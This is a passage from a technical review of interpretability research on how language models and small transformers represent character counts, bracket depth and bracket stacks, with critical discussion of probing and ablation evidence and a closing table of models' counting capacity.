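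How well a linear probe can read a model's count doesn't always match how well the model predicts line breaks. The two Pythia models have almost equally readable counts, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many line breaks. Gemma-3-4B comes from a family that breaks lines well, yet its count is hard to read with a linear probe. Counting is only part of the task, and a model may also store its count in a form that a linear probe reads poorly.

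In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the two leading components complete one turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the width at which T-Tech wrapped all its text. Random steps would also make about two thirds of a turn over whatever range a researcher measures, so the period may come from the choice of range. Repeating the analysis on lines of 80 characters would test this.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on the curve in Llama-3.1-8B. The first three principal components of the model's average activations at each count explain 96.8 percent of the variance in those averages. As the count grows, two components rotate and the third rises almost steadily, so the curve is a helix that includes a magnitude along one direction. Removing all three components together made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three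 random dimensions had little effect. This doesn't show whether the model relies on the rotating part, the rising part or both.

Todd and colleagues also trained the model to make its helix more regular. They adjusted a small set of added weights so that the activations for count c moved towards

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi c}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi c}{T},\; \frac{c}{T}\right),$$

where T is the number of characters in a full turn. The training never rewarded the model for a correct line break, but its average error still fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the task lowered it to 4.6.

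This supports the helix less strongly than it first appears to. When the researchers copied only the three improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell no lower than 12.9, so most of the benefit must have come from changes elsewhere in the activations. They recovered much of it by copying a different low-dimensional subspace or activations from later layers. The helix is a useful training target, but the model's later layers apparently don't rely on these three coordinates alone.

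The comparison by rotation also appears in a much larger model and in other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in one layer read the target length, and their combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. As in Haiku, the heads cover overlapping ranges of the remaining distance.

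In a second test, the model continued a list of random strings of equal length. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from a list of shorter strings, the model usually ended the new string near the shorter length. For strings of 5 to 49 characters, target lengths in the heads' keys and current positions in their queries lie on similar curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku. In two of the heads, keys and queries match best when the current position is close to the target length.

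Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where the output of these heads resembled the end of a sentence. They found some near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in aligned tables. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples show how varied the uses are but not how common.

The curve forms during training at about the time it becomes useful. In the 2026 conference paper *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines in fixed-width synthetic text. Accurate line breaks appeared during an abrupt change in training, which was driven mainly by the formation of an ordered curve for the character count. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve approached its final shape.

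During this transition, updates to the attention weights were confined to a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards in one direction. This is typical of training that leaves a saddle point, where progress is slow until the weights start to move along a downward-curving direction. Smaller initial weights delayed the transition. These results tie the curve to the behaviour more closely than probing a finished model can, although, again, removing the subspace doesn't show whether the bend itself matters.

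### Bracket depth and other ordered quantities

Bracket depth goes down as well as up and usually stays small, whereas a character count only rises until a line break resets it. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for curves in how Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B represent bracket depth and four other ordered quantities. As in the Haiku study, they averaged the activations for each value and applied PCA to the averages.

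| Quantity | Best probe score on new data | Components needed for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, 0 to 10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column, 0 to 8 | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Python indentation, 0 to 5 levels | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row, 0 to 14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth lies on a one-dimensional curve like the one for character counts. Their main evidence is that the first component holds over 90 percent of the variance among the eleven averages. But they also compared the averages in Gemma-2-2B and found that depth 0 has a distinct direction and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One outlier is enough to produce the 90 percent, even if the other ten averages are in no order. For example, if depth 0 lies 10 units from the centre of the other ten, and each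 of those lies 1 unit from that centre in any direction, the first component still captures at least 90 percent of the variance.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so it doesn't establish how depths 2 to 10 are arranged. Depths above zero would have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other if depth were a magnitude along one direction, and close to 1 if the model only distinguished "inside brackets" from "outside". Listing each average's coordinate along the first component would help separate these possibilities, since a magnitude code should give values that increase steadily with depth.

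The probe results suggest that the models hold some information about depth, but don't show how much. The probes were right on at least 99 percent of the training tokens and only 53 to 57 percent of new ones. Each probe had 4,000 training activations with more than 2,000 entries each, so it could easily have memorized many of them. Bassi and Tomar compare the test scores with a chance level of 9 percent, which assumes that all eleven depths are equally common. If shallow brackets were much more frequent than deep ones, always guessing the most common depth would do better than 9 percent.

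Bassi and Tomar attribute the gap between training and test scores to the tokens themselves. Particular bracket tokens were common at particular depths in their data, so a probe could partly guess the depth from the token. They also classify bracket depth as computable from the token alone, which is wrong in general because the same `(` can open the first level or the fifth. The synthetic half of the data was also flawed, because every closing bracket was `)` whatever the opening bracket had been.

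Two other measurements are open to the same objection. Bassi and Tomar score how much each attention head rearranges the averages by comparing the distances between them before and after applying the head's query matrix. The scores for brackets were low, which they interpret as evidence that the curve already exists before attention acts. But ten of the 55 distances involve depth 0. If these are far larger than the rest, they dominate the comparison, and a head could reorder all the other depths and still score low.

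In the other measurement, they replaced three leading directions of an activation with those from a token at a different depth. The bracket probe's accuracy fell by 26 to 42 percentage points, while replacing random directions made almost no difference. This confirms that the probe relies on those three directions but, as Bassi and Tomar point out, it doesn't test whether the model uses the same information to predict the next token.

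Their result for indentation, another form of nesting, is stronger. The probes were accurate on new data, and some heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged the averages strongly while keeping the levels roughly in order, much as boundary heads do with character counts. Heads in the same model also rearranged the averages for the size of numbers, but did not keep them in order. Heads in the Gemma models rearranged the indentation averages much less. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, the first component suddenly accounts for nearly all the variance for indentation and for table rows. A few coordinates with very large values could cause this jump without any change in how the model represents the quantities.

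A fairer test for brackets would leave out depth 0 and compare the same token, such as `(`, at different depths. Researchers could then replace the average for depth 3 with the average for depth 1 and check whether the model predicts fewer closing brackets. Depths up to 10 cover a short range, so even a nearly straight code could be enough to distinguish them, by the resolution argument of Gurnee and colleagues.

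## The view that a stack is spread over many dimensions

With k types of bracket, a stack of depth d has k^d possible contents, so storing it takes much more than a counter. With four types and a depth of 3, there are 4³ = 64 possibilities. A network could give each its own direction, but at depth 6 it would need 4,096 directions.

An additive code avoids this growth. It has one vector for each combination of slot and bracket type, with slot 1 at the bottom of the stack, and it represents a stack as the sum of the vectors for its open brackets. Suppose each slot has four dimensions, one to mark it as occupied and three to give the type:

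| Bracket in the slot | Slot's four numbers |
|---|---|
| `(` | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| `[` | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| `{` | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| `<` | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| none | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The stack `(` `{` `[` then becomes the twelve numbers (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1). Replacing the middle bracket changes only the middle four. Twelve dimensions are enough to represent all 64 three-bracket stacks and the 21 shallower ones, and each further slot adds only four dimensions. There is no reason to expect these blocks to align with a trained network's own coordinates. After a rotation, every coordinate mixes all the slots, but a linear map can still recover each one.

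In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020), Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues calculated how much memory recurrent networks need for a stack. With 100,000 bracket types and a maximum depth of 3, using one hidden unit for each possible combination of stack contents would take about 10¹⁵ units. Using one unit for each bracket type in each slot takes 300,000, and writing each type in binary takes 150. At fixed precision, no recurrent method can improve on the binary code by more than a constant factor. A transformer can look back at earlier text, so it might store only part of the stack.

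### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

The main evidence for an additive stack code in a pretrained transformer comes from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). They mainly wanted to test whether the shape of the loss around a component's trained weights reflects the component's causal role, so they needed a circuit identified by other means. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward layer, for a total of 144 components.

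The model read random bracket strings with two or four bracket types. The researchers scored it only where the next token was a closing bracket, and counted it as correct if it ranked the right closer above every other token in its vocabulary. With four types, the model was correct at 59.5 percent of these positions. At another 31 percent it preferred an opening bracket, which is usually a legal continuation too. When the researchers compared only the four closers, the right one ranked first at 86 percent of positions, so the model tracks the required type better than its accuracy suggests.

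Ji and colleagues removed components one at a time, and restored them one by one to a heavily ablated model. They then used attention patterns, probes and patching to sort 26 components into five stages. Layer numbers in the table start at 0. The "closer subspace" is the three dimensions that distinguish the output vectors of the four closers.

| Stage | Components | Result of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
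| Encode the token | Feed-forward layer 0 and the eight heads beside it | A lookup table with one entry per token can replace the feed-forward layer |
| Update the stack | Feed-forward layers 1 to 5, one head in layer 1, two in layer 2 | Removing the stack subspace lowers accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8% |
| Read the required type | Three heads in layer 7, one in layer 9, one in layer 14 | Removing the closer subspace from the layer-14 head costs 8.2 points |
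| Map the type to a closer | Feed-forward layer 11 | Removing the closer subspace costs 8.4 points |
| Shape the final prediction | Feed-forward layers 13 to 15 | Removing the closer subspace from any one of them gains 2.5 to 2.8 points |

The stage names come from the textbook stack algorithm, and the experiments support some of them better than others. Any record of earlier brackets has to arrive through attention, but most of what the eight heads in layer 0 contribute on synthetic strings is the same whichever brackets came before. Setting all their outputs to zero halves the model's preference for the right closer over a wrong one, while replacing each output with its average at that position lowers the preference by only 4 percent. The heads that read the required type also attend to the open brackets in the text, so the circuit doesn't rely only on a stored stack.

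### Where the 24 dimensions come from

To find the stack subspace, Ji and colleagues fitted the residual stream **h** at each layer with a linear regression on the contents of the stack:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\mathbf{o}_i + \mathbf{e}_{i,\sigma_i}\right).$$

Here σᵢ is the type of bracket in slot i, **o**ᵢ is a vector for the slot being occupied, and **e** is an offset for the type. The four offsets at a slot sum to zero, so they span at most three dimensions. With **o**ᵢ included, each slot contributes four dimensions, and six slots contribute 24.

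The number 24 thus follows from the design of the regression. The procedure drops a direction only if it is less than a millionth as strong as the strongest one, so noise alone could keep all 24. A second fit suggests that the model uses fewer. On fully nested strings up to 15 deep, the regression could have produced 60 independent directions, but at layer 10 just ten accounted for 95 percent of the squared size of the fitted vectors. The slots must therefore largely share directions.

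It takes four directions to capture 90 percent of the squared size of the 15 occupancy vectors, which would all be parallel if the model stored depth as a magnitude along one direction. That would fit a path that bends through several dimensions, like the curve for character counts. However, in a fully nested string such as `([{}])`, depth equals position until the first closing bracket, so the regression may have attributed some effects of position to depth.

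The type offsets keep a similar shape from slot to slot but grow longer by an average of 14 percent per slot, so those at slot 15 are about six times as long as those at slot 1. This growth is far too small for a single linear map to read the top bracket's type, so later layers need another way to select the top slot. Such a map would be enough if all slots shared the same type directions and each slot's offsets were at least twice as long as those of the slot below, because the top bracket would then always outweigh the rest. Recurrent networks sometimes learn layered codes of this kind.

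### What removing the subspace does

Ji and colleagues removed the 24 dimensions from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack and tested the model on 384 new strings. Accuracy on closers fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. When they removed random subspaces of the same size, accuracy stayed between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. No single component accounts for the whole drop. Removing the subspace from feed-forward layer 3 alone lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, while removing it from layer 1 or layer 2 alone made little difference.

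The damaged model's accuracy of 14.8 percent is below the 25 percent it would get by choosing among the four closers at random, so it must often rank a token that isn't a closer first. It also keeps 37 percent of its original preference for the right closer over a wrong one. The removal therefore seems to damage both the model's tendency to close a bracket at all and its memory of which bracket to close. The subspace contains both occupancy and type, and removing each separately would show how much of the damage comes from losing the types, which distinguish a stack from a counter.

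The random subspaces are a weak comparison for the same reason as in Singh's test. A random 24-dimensional subspace of Pythia-1B's 2,048-dimensional residual stream contains on average about 1 percent of a vector's squared length, whereas the stack regression explained 8 to 13 percent of the variance on the fully nested strings.

The researchers also measured how well linear probes could read each slot at layer 5, before and after removing the stack subspace from feed-forward layers 1 to 5.

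| Slot, from the bottom | Intact model | Stack subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 45.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 60.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 37.1% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 20.5% | 49.0% |

Slots become harder to read towards the top. If errors at different slots were independent, the probes would get all four brackets right only about 14 percent of the time. The decline may partly reflect a shortage of training data, since a batch the size of the training set has only about 560 positions with a fourth open bracket. Another bias raises the probes' accuracy. They predict the stack just before the current token, which the model has already seen, and if that token is a closing bracket, it reveals the type of the bracket that was on top.

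In the opposite test, the researchers kept only a few named subspaces in the outputs of 24 components. Subspaces for the token, the stack and the closer, with 38 dimensions in total, preserved 45 percent of the model's preference for the right closer. Adding position and the stack directions from neighbouring layers raised this to 76 percent but required 70 to 190 dimensions. Principal component analysis, which makes no assumptions about brackets, preserved 90 percent with 128 dimensions per feed-forward layer and 64 per head. The named variables therefore capture much of the computation but miss a substantial part.

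Removing the subspace also lowered accuracy on brackets in natural text, from 83.6 to 58.2 percent, although this test covered only 177 closing brackets and had no random subspaces for comparison. All of these results come from one model.

None of the tests establishes that the code is additive. The regression has no terms for combinations of slots, so it can't detect a code in which the vector for `[` in slot 2 depends on the bracket in slot 1. For such a code, the regression would still return a 24-dimensional subspace, and removing that subspace might still impair the model badly. Comparing the fit with that of a regression that includes such terms would test additivity more directly.

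### Depth is readable before training

Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of the model, including one from before training began. Ji and colleagues used them to check when nesting depth and the distance back to the most recent open bracket become readable at layer 2. On strings with two bracket types, a linear probe for depth already reached an R² of 0.864 in the untrained network. A probe for the distance had an R² of 0.034 before training, 0.558 after 2,000 steps and 0.684 at the end of training.

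Depth is readable so early because random attention is nearly equal attention. Suppose the random weights turn `(` into the value vector (2, 1) and `)` into (−1, 3). After ten brackets, equal attention gives:

| Openers | Closers | Depth | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | (0.5, 2.0) |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | (0.8, 1.8) |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | (1.1, 1.6) |

The outputs are evenly spaced along a line, so a linear probe can read the depth. An average can't give the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket, because that distance depends on the order of the brackets. The prefixes `(()` and `()(` contain the same brackets, but the most recent unclosed bracket is two tokens back in `(()` and is the current token in `()(`.

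A high score for a depth probe is therefore not evidence that training taught the model to track depth. This affects the results of *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, in which Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn compared their depth probes with probes trained on scrambled labels. This comparison rules out memorization by the probe, but depth probes could also outscore scrambled-label probes on an untrained network. They also confirmed that their probes find depth in a network compiled from a known Dyck-1 program. This shows that the probes can detect a counter that is there, but an untrained network is needed to measure how well they score when nothing has been learned.

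The objection applies to the slot-by-slot probes in Pythia-1B, which the researchers ran only on the fully trained model, but not to removal experiments, which test whether the model uses the information. The distance probe can also score above zero before training. With four bracket types, its score started at 0.226, rose to 0.637 and ended at 0.589.

Probes can also score well on untrained networks in other fields. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) cites surprisingly accurate probes on randomly initialized language models. It recommends also measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which separates trained from random networks much better. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe for how drug-like a molecule is scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. However, probes for some quantities do need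 a trained network. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), which studies transformers that follow a chain of links from item to item, probes for the items along the chain stayed within 0.008 of chance on an untrained network.

### Additive codes in other transformers

Experiments on other tasks make an additive stack code more plausible. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. A code for the joint state of all five would vary in 242 dimensions, while a sum of five separate codes needs ten. Training reduced the number of dimensions that held 95 percent of the variance from about 100 to 11, and the codes for the five processes became nearly perpendicular. When the researchers added noise that made the separate codes lose information,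 the networks still learned those codes first and expanded into more dimensions later.

The slots of a stack are less independent than these processes, because only the top slot can change and a slot can be occupied only if all the slots below it are. But in a random string, the types of the open brackets are independent of each other given the depth, so a joint code for them would waste dimensions in the same way.

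McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested additive codes for lists, program code and sentences. Their method assigns a vector to each item and another to each position, multiplies every number in the item's vector by every number in its position's vector, and adds the results across items. A final linear map turns the sum into an approximation of the network's activation. They then replaced the activation with this approximation and checked whether the network still gave the right output.

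One of their small transformers had to pass a list of up to six letters through a single vector. The approximation reproduced the transformer's full output for at least 97 percent of lists on average, whether the task was to copy, reverse or interleave the letters. They also edited single slots by subtracting the vector for the old item at a position and adding the vector for the new one. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, changing one element of a Python list this way produced the expected output in 99 of 100 cases. The average across 31 kinds of edit was 90 percent.

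Editing is a stricter test than removal, because the model must respond correctly to the new content, not just fail without the old. A test for brackets would replace `[` with `{` in the top slot of Pythia-1B's stack code and check whether the model then gives `}` a higher probability than `]`.

Experiments on lists show that the numbering of positions matters, although they don't test whether a model drops brackets once they close. McCoy and colleagues had to choose a numbering before fitting, and the fit could fail badly if they chose wrong. In networks that reverse a list, counting positions from the end generally worked better than counting from the start. Closing brackets also reverses their order, since `(` `{` `[` closes as `]` `}` `)`. Ji and colleagues numbered their slots from the bottom of the stack, but numbering from the top would keep the bracket that must close next in the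 same slot at every depth.

The best numbering also depends on the task. At the full stop ending a sentence, the way seven language models stored the words fitted their linear order better than their grammatical roles. Grammatical roles fitted better when GPT-OSS-20b had to transform sentences, for example from active to passive.

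## The view that the stack is looked up and not stored

A transformer may not need to encode the whole stack if it can find the matching opening bracket in the text whenever it has to close one. With twenty bracket types, copying one type takes about 4.3 bits, compared with about 43 bits to store the types of ten open brackets.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes lookup as a general strategy. A transformer keeps its whole history, so it can select the relevant parts only when it makes a prediction. This also avoids updating a stack token by token, which would use up the transformer's layers.

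The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code contain a simple lookup. A Python string has to close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the 12-node circuit that predicts the closing mark, the first feed-forward layer detects opening quotation marks and classifies them as single or double. A later attention head uses the detection as its key and the classification as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

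That head can attend to any opening mark, because only one string is open. With nested brackets, the head has to pick one opener among many, so the model still has to compute something about the nesting.

Mozer and colleagues likewise distinguish retrieving an earlier token from tracking a changing situation. In one example, Google's Gemini 3 had to think of a number and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60 and to 41, then "higher" to 70. All its earlier answers were in the text, but no single one gave the range of numbers still possible. Depth is easier to track because it is a sum, which one attention layer can compute.

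### Blocking one attention link

Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence for lookup. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10), using residual streams of 16, 32 and 64 dimensions. The models reached 98.2 to 100 percent on the main score, which is accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 tokens after their openers. Sharma and colleagues also trained four 64-dimensional models on harder versions of the language, with up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of 18.

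The researchers probed for nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting tree, and the top of the stack. In the 64-dimensional base model, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance, while the top-of-stack probe was perfect. When they fitted the depth probe on short strings and tested it on long ones, its correlation fell to 0.18. The top-of-stack probe remained perfect, and the model still closed at least 99.4 percent of distant pairs correctly.

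The first layer spreads its attention widely. After a closing bracket, the second layer puts 98 percent or more of its attention on the opener at the top of the stack. To test whether the model depends on this link, the researchers blocked it by setting its attention score to minus infinity. Accuracy on distant pairs in the harder versions fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link.

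The remaining accuracy is almost exactly what a model would get by guessing among the closing brackets:

| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the link blocked | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

If these models also stored the bracket type somewhere else that they could use, accuracy should have stayed above the guessing level.

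Activation patching supports this view. The researchers changed the type of one opener so that the model chose the wrong closer, then copied in activations from the original string at the position where the model makes that choice. Copying them before the second attention layer did nothing to restore the correct prediction, so that position did not yet hold a usable copy of the type. Copying them after this layer restored the prediction fully, but the researchers note that this is guaranteed because only computations within that position remain.

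Removing depth or distance from the residual stream did far less damage. Removing depth had no effect in the harder versions. Removing eight dimensions found by the distance probe lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, whereas removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 48.5. The readout has to distinguish 42 tokens using 64 dimensions, so a random subspace probably overlaps with directions it needs.

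These removals are weaker evidence than blocking the link. The readout must use the type of the top bracket, yet removing the direction that a top-of-stack probe found also did much less damage than blocking the link. Removing a probe's direction can therefore miss information that the model uses. The score also covers only positions where a bracket closes, so a model that had lost depth information could predict a closing bracket when none is open, or exceed the maximum depth, without losing accuracy.

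Sharma and colleagues repeated the tests on template sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject despite up to three distracting nouns. Four models were over 99 percent accurate. Blocking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance accuracy. The fourth also used the first layer, and it failed when the researchers blocked the link in both layers.

One bracket model also relied on specialized attention in the first layer. First-layer attention depends only on tokens and their positions, so it can't compare depths. How this model finds the right opening bracket is unknown. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that both tasks favour lookup, because a single earlier token determines the answer.

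### Depth as an address

The two-layer generator designed by Yao and colleagues uses depth as the address for its lookup. Sharma and colleagues found signs of a similar mechanism in their trained models. When they removed the directions found by their probes from the queries and keys of the second attention layer, attention to the correct opener fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. This suggests that the models use these directions to find the opener.

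This test doesn't establish that depth itself is the address, for two reasons. First, the researchers report no comparison with random directions for it, although removing random directions from the residual stream did severe damage. Second, because their depth probe predicts a single number, it finds only one direction, and subspaces of 8 to 32 dimensions must come mostly from the distance probe.

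It does help explain why removing depth was harmless for Sharma and colleagues but disastrous for Singh:

| Removal | Language | Where | What still had to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, depth direction | Shuffle-k | Final state | Linear readout | Almost no string entirely correct |
| Sharma and colleagues, depth directions | Dyck-(k, D) | Residual stream, apparently after the last layer | Readout | No loss on distant pairs |
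| Sharma and colleagues, probe directions | Dyck-(k, D) | Queries and keys of the second layer | Finding the opener | Attention to the opener collapses |

After `([` in Shuffle-k, both `)` and `]` are legal, but finding the most recent opener would reveal only one of them. In Dyck-k, `]` is the only legal closer, and once attention has copied the opener's type, the choice of closer no longer depends on depth. Removing depth at the end therefore destroys information the Shuffle-k model still uses, but it happens too late to affect the lookup in the Dyck-k model.

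The difference in scoring widens the gap, because Singh's score also counts errors about whether any bracket can close at all. Scoring the Dyck models the same way might reveal some dependence on depth. A better comparison would train the same architecture on both languages and remove depth before and after the second attention layer.

The results from Pythia-1B may also be consistent with lookup because of where the removal took place. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* removed a stack subspace from early layers, before later heads read the required type from the text. That subspace could hold types that the model uses directly, or it could mainly help the later heads find the right opener.

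### Solving brackets without stack-like attention

A clear attention pattern can suggest that a transformer looks up the stack, even if no one has tested whether it does. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) reported attention maps compatible with a stack-based recognizer. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer doesn't need such a pattern and found that standard training usually doesn't produce one.

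Their theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each token. In the second layer, an earlier token with attention score s and value vector **v** contributes e^s **v** to a sum, after the mean of **v** has been subtracted. Layer normalization then sets the length of the sum. To be correct at every length, the network has to make each matched pair cancel:

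$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{close}} = \mathbf{0}.$$

The proof repeatedly inserts the same matched pair. Suppose the rest of the string contributes (0, 1) if the top of the stack is round and (0, −1) if it is square, and each inserted pair adds (0.1, 0). After 100 pairs, the sums are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which normalize to about (0.995, 0.100) and (0.995, −0.100). After 10,000 pairs, the second number is only ±0.001. A continuous feed-forward layer eventually can't separate the two cases, although they need different closing brackets. For models trained up to length N, Wen and colleagues prove that the leftover from each pair has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N.

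Lookup can satisfy this condition, but so can equal attention to every token. Suppose each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, which an opening bracket adds and its closing bracket subtracts. After `([]{}`, the two inner pairs cancel and only the direction for a round bracket at depth 1 remains. The network can then read the top of the stack from the directions for the current depth.

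In this solution, the network rebuilds an additive stack code from the text at every position. Attending to the whole text therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network uses lookup, because it can use that attention either to retrieve one bracket or to reconstruct the entire stack.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on Dyck-(2, 4), using strings of fewer than 28 tokens. The models chose the final closing bracket correctly at least 97 percent of the time, but most of their second-layer attention patterns didn't single out the top of the stack. Models restricted to equal attention were over 99 percent accurate.

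The attention patterns also varied with the random initialization. The researchers compared 40 models on the same 16-bracket prefix by summing the squared differences between their attention weights. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with a position code and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to output a simple code for type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so most of the variation seems to depend on what the first layer learns.

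Among models with a fixed first layer, those whose matched pairs cancelled less completely also did worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. The researchers then penalized models during training for changing a prediction when a balanced block was added to the front of the string. This penalty made matched pairs cancel more completely and improved accuracy on long strings.

The number of possible stacks may explain why these models differ from those of Sharma and colleagues. The cancelling solution above needs one direction for each bracket type at each depth. Dyck-(2, 4) needs 8 directions, which fit easily into the 50 dimensions of Wen and colleagues' models. Dyck-(20, 10) needs 200, more than the 64 dimensions of Sharma and colleagues' largest model. A denser code might still fit, but lookup avoids the need for one. Training models of the same width on increasing numbers of bracket types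 would show whether they switch from cancellation to lookup.

Blocking random links lowered the score of Sharma and colleagues' models by only 1.4 points, which is some further evidence against cancellation. A cancelling network should make frequent errors under this test, because hiding a closer leaves its opener in the sum. In `()[`, for example, hiding `)` would leave both a round and a square bracket at depth 1.

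### When a clear pattern misleads

An attention pattern that looks meaningful may have nothing to do with the task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy bracket strings, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. That pattern doesn't explain how the model copies, because the residual stream already carries each token to the output.

Two heads can also attend to the same tokens but use them differently. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) describes two such heads in a code model. One promotes the correct number of closing parentheses, while the other always promotes two, even when the code needs three or four.

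Removing a head can also be hard to interpret. *SMolLM* (2026) studies small language models that write molecules as text and apply the same layers eight times. Removing one head from one of these models lowered the share of valid molecules by 23 points, and the paper concludes that bracket matching depends on this head. Yet removing the whole first pass lowered the share by only 0.5 points. Later passes may be able to match brackets when the first pass is missing, but not when its output is faulty. In a smaller model, the heads involved changed with the random seed.

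### Checking nesting or only counting

Models with the same accuracy can learn different rules, not just different ways of carrying out the same rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings with one bracket type. Every valid training string was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of openers and closers. A model could therefore classify all the training strings correctly either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two totals.

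All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are wrongly nested. None of the 90 one-layer models learned to check nesting. Most compared the two totals, and 18 judged the new strings by their first symbol. Two-layer models tended to check nesting, and three-layer models varied widely. Only three of the 270 models rejected every badly nested string.

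The failure of the one-layer models fits the C-RASP program for Dyck-1, which needs a second round of counting to check the nesting.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, from the end of the string, attend differently to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones than to other positions. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96 percent rejected most badly nested strings. But about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

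Many of these heads don't help the model check nesting. When the researchers forced all heads to attend equally, models with one type of head accepted more badly nested strings, as expected, but models with the more common type rejected more of them, so those heads had been working against the rule they predicted. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 points on average, so an ablation test on those strings alone would not have shown most of this.

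Small changes to the training data can shift the choice between the two rules. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) started from a theory that training favours whichever solution leaves the weights more slack. They used models from the earlier study to estimate how each training string affects the slack of the two solutions. They then replaced some invalid training strings with strings of types that should favour one rule, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

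With the original data, the new models rejected 31 percent of badly nested strings on average. Adding strings that were valid except for two extra closers at the end, such as `(())))`, reduced the rejection rate to 0.4 percent, and all 100 models learned to compare the total numbers of openers and closers. Adding strings with nearly equal totals that spent most of their length below depth zero raised the rate to 49.7 percent.

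The theory explains the first result better than the second. Strings with two extra closers reduced the slack of the nesting solution, as Wang and Murfet intended. Wang and Murfet expected the other strings to reduce the slack of the counting solution, but those strings increased the slack of both solutions, with a larger increase for the nesting solution. Both rules classified every added string correctly. Two research groups could therefore train the same architecture on slightly different bracket strings, get perfect scores, and find different algorithms in their models.

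## Where pretrained models lose count

Pretrained language models often miscount the items in lists that take up only a tiny part of their input. Either the model never forms an exact count, or it forms one that doesn't reach the output. As with bracket depth, a successful probe alone doesn't show which happened.

### How far models count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models how many items were in strings such as `a,a,a,a`. They lengthened the strings step by step and accepted only the exact number. They define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which exact answers are no longer the majority.

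The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the tests allowed up to 3,000. Across models grouped by release year, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. Some newer models can't count as far as their predecessors. For example, capacity fell from 622 to 133 over three successive Claude Opus releases.

| Model | Counting capacity |
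|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 627 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 518 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 |
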